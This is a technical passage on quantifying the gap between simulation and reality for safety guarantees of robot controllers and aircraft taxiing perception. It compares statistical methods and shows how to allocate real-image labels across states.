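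4. Add $L\,r$, where $L$ limits how quickly the difference and the fitted function can change between grid points.

Sangeerth and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that had to stay within a range of angles. In the PyBullet simulator, a controller designed with the mathematical model alone failed to keep the pendulum in that range. A controller designed to tolerate any error up to $\gamma$ succeeded, but from a smaller set of starting positions. Reducing $r$ from 0.011 to 0.0022 cut the largest gap in angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.056. They describe the guarantee as 100% correct, but it is only as reliable as their estimate of $L$, which comes from a finite number of samples.

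In step 3, engineers must choose the general form of the function, and a poor choice makes the bound too loose. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, avoid this choice by fitting a neural network. For a small wheeled robot, collecting the data and fitting the network took about a day and a half.

Both versions assume that a simulator gives the same result every time. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a TurtleBot, another small wheeled robot, 1,000 times from the same start in a simulator with random disturbances. With a controller based on the 2024 method, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. With their new function, which bounds the gap between the model and the simulator's average result, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The guarantee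 holds with a probability of about 96%, but it applies only to the average path. An average path can pass safely between two obstacles while individual runs hit one or the other, so the evidence that individual runs are safe comes from the experiment.

The TurtleBot bounds are also very loose. The published bound on the position error is about 0.112 per time step, although the robot can move at most 0.01 in that time. Inserting the printed constants into the paper's formula gives about 0.02 instead, which is still twice the largest possible movement.

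These methods cover the dynamics $f$ but not perception (the output of a camera and network), and they compare a mathematical model with a simulator rather than with the real world. All three papers assume that the simulator is close to reality, and the 2026 paper leaves measuring the gap between the two with real data to future work.

The idea itself would carry over to perception. Engineers could look for a function $\gamma(s)$ that limits the difference between simulated and real error rates in each state:

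$$|\alpha_{\text{real}}(s,\hat{s})-\alpha_{\text{sim}}(s,\hat{s})| \le \gamma(s)$$

Widening the simulated probabilities by $\gamma(s)$ would give an interval Markov model that existing software can check. Real labels from a few states could then help bound the gap in neighbouring states. In the example, the real images are consistent with a gap of up to 21.5 points in the centre. If the engineers also know that the gap changes by at most 4 points per metre, and the simulated rate one metre to the side is 97%, they can conclude without any real images from that position that the real rate there is at least $97-21.5-4 = 71.5\%$.

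Cleaveland and colleagues make a related assumption when they fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance. On a taxiway, smoothness could fail at skid marks, where TaxiNet's errors change abruptly. The figure of 4 points per metre would also have to come from real measurements in at least some pairs of neighbouring states.

### The same row over twenty steps

Small differences in a row grow when the aircraft uses it repeatedly. Suppose the network has the same probability $p$ of a correct estimate in each of 20 steps and the errors are independent. The chance of no misreading is then $p^{20}$:

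| Method | Correct estimates | Interval | No misreading in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 97.9% | 97.6–98.1% | 65% (61–69%) |
| Real images alone | 85% | 76.5–91.4% | 4% (0.5–16%) |
| Discounted prior, weight 0.01 | 91.1% | 86.8–94.6% | 15% (6–33%) |
| Paired correction | 86% | 79.6–92.4% | 5% (1–20%) |
| Reweighting for glare | 93% | 91.9–94.1% | 23% (19–30%) |
| Simulation widened by 5 points | – | 92.7–100% | 22–100% |

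One misreading rarely causes an accident, so these percentages are not probabilities of safety. If losing the aircraft takes three misreadings in a row, the methods differ even more. With the pooled rate, the chance of such a run within 20 steps is 0.017%. With the real rate of 85% correct readings, it is 5.1%, about 300 times as high. A safety analysis based on the pooled row could therefore lead to the approval of a system that fails on about one trip in twenty.

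Both figures depend on the errors being independent, and none of the methods in the table corrects for errors that come in runs. Engineers could treat glare as a separate environment condition with its own row, as Watson and colleagues do for bright and dark light, but they would then have to split the 100 real images between two rows.

### Where to spend the real labels

Since simulation adds so little to this row, the choice of which real images to label matters more. The best choice depends on how much each row affects the final probability. Let $v_s$ be the expected number of steps in state $s$, $h_s$ the increase in the probability of an accident when the network is wrong there once, and $p_s$ its error rate. For a fixed total number of labels, the estimated accident probability is most precise when the number of labels per state is proportional to

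$$v_s\,h_s\sqrt{p_s(1-p_s)}$$

Survey statisticians use the same rule, called Neyman allocation, to divide interviews among groups of people.

Suppose an aircraft spends 18 of 20 steps near the centreline and 2 near the edge of the taxiway, with an error rate of about 15% in both places. A wrong estimate raises the chance of leaving the taxiway by 0.1 percentage points near the centreline and by 20 points near the edge. The accident probability is then about 6%. With 100 labels in total, the rule puts 4 near the centreline and 96 near the edge:

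| Labels near the centreline | Labels near the edge | Standard error of the accident probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 50 | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 96 | 1.5 points |

Ordinary taxiing would produce roughly the first division, which would need about 900 labels to match the precision of the last. Using the last division saves far more than adding the 10,000 simulated images, though collecting 96 images near the edge may cost more than collecting 900 near the centreline. Dividing each share by the square root of its cost per label adjusts the rule for such differences.

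Every state needs a minimum number of labels, and the rule should divide only the rest. Four images without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 60%, so a worst-case analysis would assume a rate close to that near the centreline.

For a safety proof, a large gap between simulation and reality is worth measuring only where perception errors do harm. Badithela and colleagues would instead put extra real trials where the gap is largest. If the errors there are harmless, labelling more images of them won't make the estimate of the accident probability more precise.

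Simulation can fairly safely supply $v_s$ and $h_s$. If the simulator is wrong about which states matter, the engineers waste some labels on harmless states, but each row still comes only from its own real images. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, achieve a similar separation for policies that learn in simulation. With their method, Dejavu, the quality of the simulator affects how much real data the engineers need but not the safety guarantee. Because each test of an updated policy adds a chance of error, Dejavu reduces the permitted chance per test fast enough to keep the total below a limit, however many updates follow.

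### Published work that comes close

Dejavu decides whether a policy is safe to use and doesn't produce a table of perception errors. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) comes closer in one respect, because it uses a small amount of real data to correct a deliberately simplified simulator. For each recorded movement of a real robot, the researchers put the simulator in the matching state, give it the same command and train a network to predict the difference between the simulated and real results. They tested this on NAO, a small humanoid robot. The method corrects movement, not perception, and has no guarantee.

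One of their findings still applies to perception abstractions. A simplified state leaves out details that affect what happens next, such as whether the robot is off balance. Deng and colleagues therefore base their corrections on the history of states and commands, not just on the current state. In taxiing, low sun is a similar detail that the state leaves out. A row that depended on the last few estimates could represent persistent errors, but it would need many more labels.

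Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the dataset behind their perception abstraction is representative, and they call relaxing this assumption a challenging task for future research. Peper and colleagues use data from a new environment only to check an existing abstraction, not to improve it.

Engineers could test the combined methods without a real aircraft by letting one simulator stand in for reality. Badithela and colleagues did this for their robot arm, using two lighting settings in the same simulator. Hundreds of extra trials gave them the true average, so they could count how often each method's intervals contained it. Their intervals stayed valid, but those from a standard control-variate method could become less reliable as the number of simulations grew.

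The five image sources in *LARD 2.0* would allow a harder version of this test for perception. One source could stand in for reality and supply only 100 labelled images per state, while another supplied thousands. The remaining images from the "real" source would show which method came closest and which methods gave intervals that were too narrow. Measuring the gap to an actual runway would still require photographs taken there.
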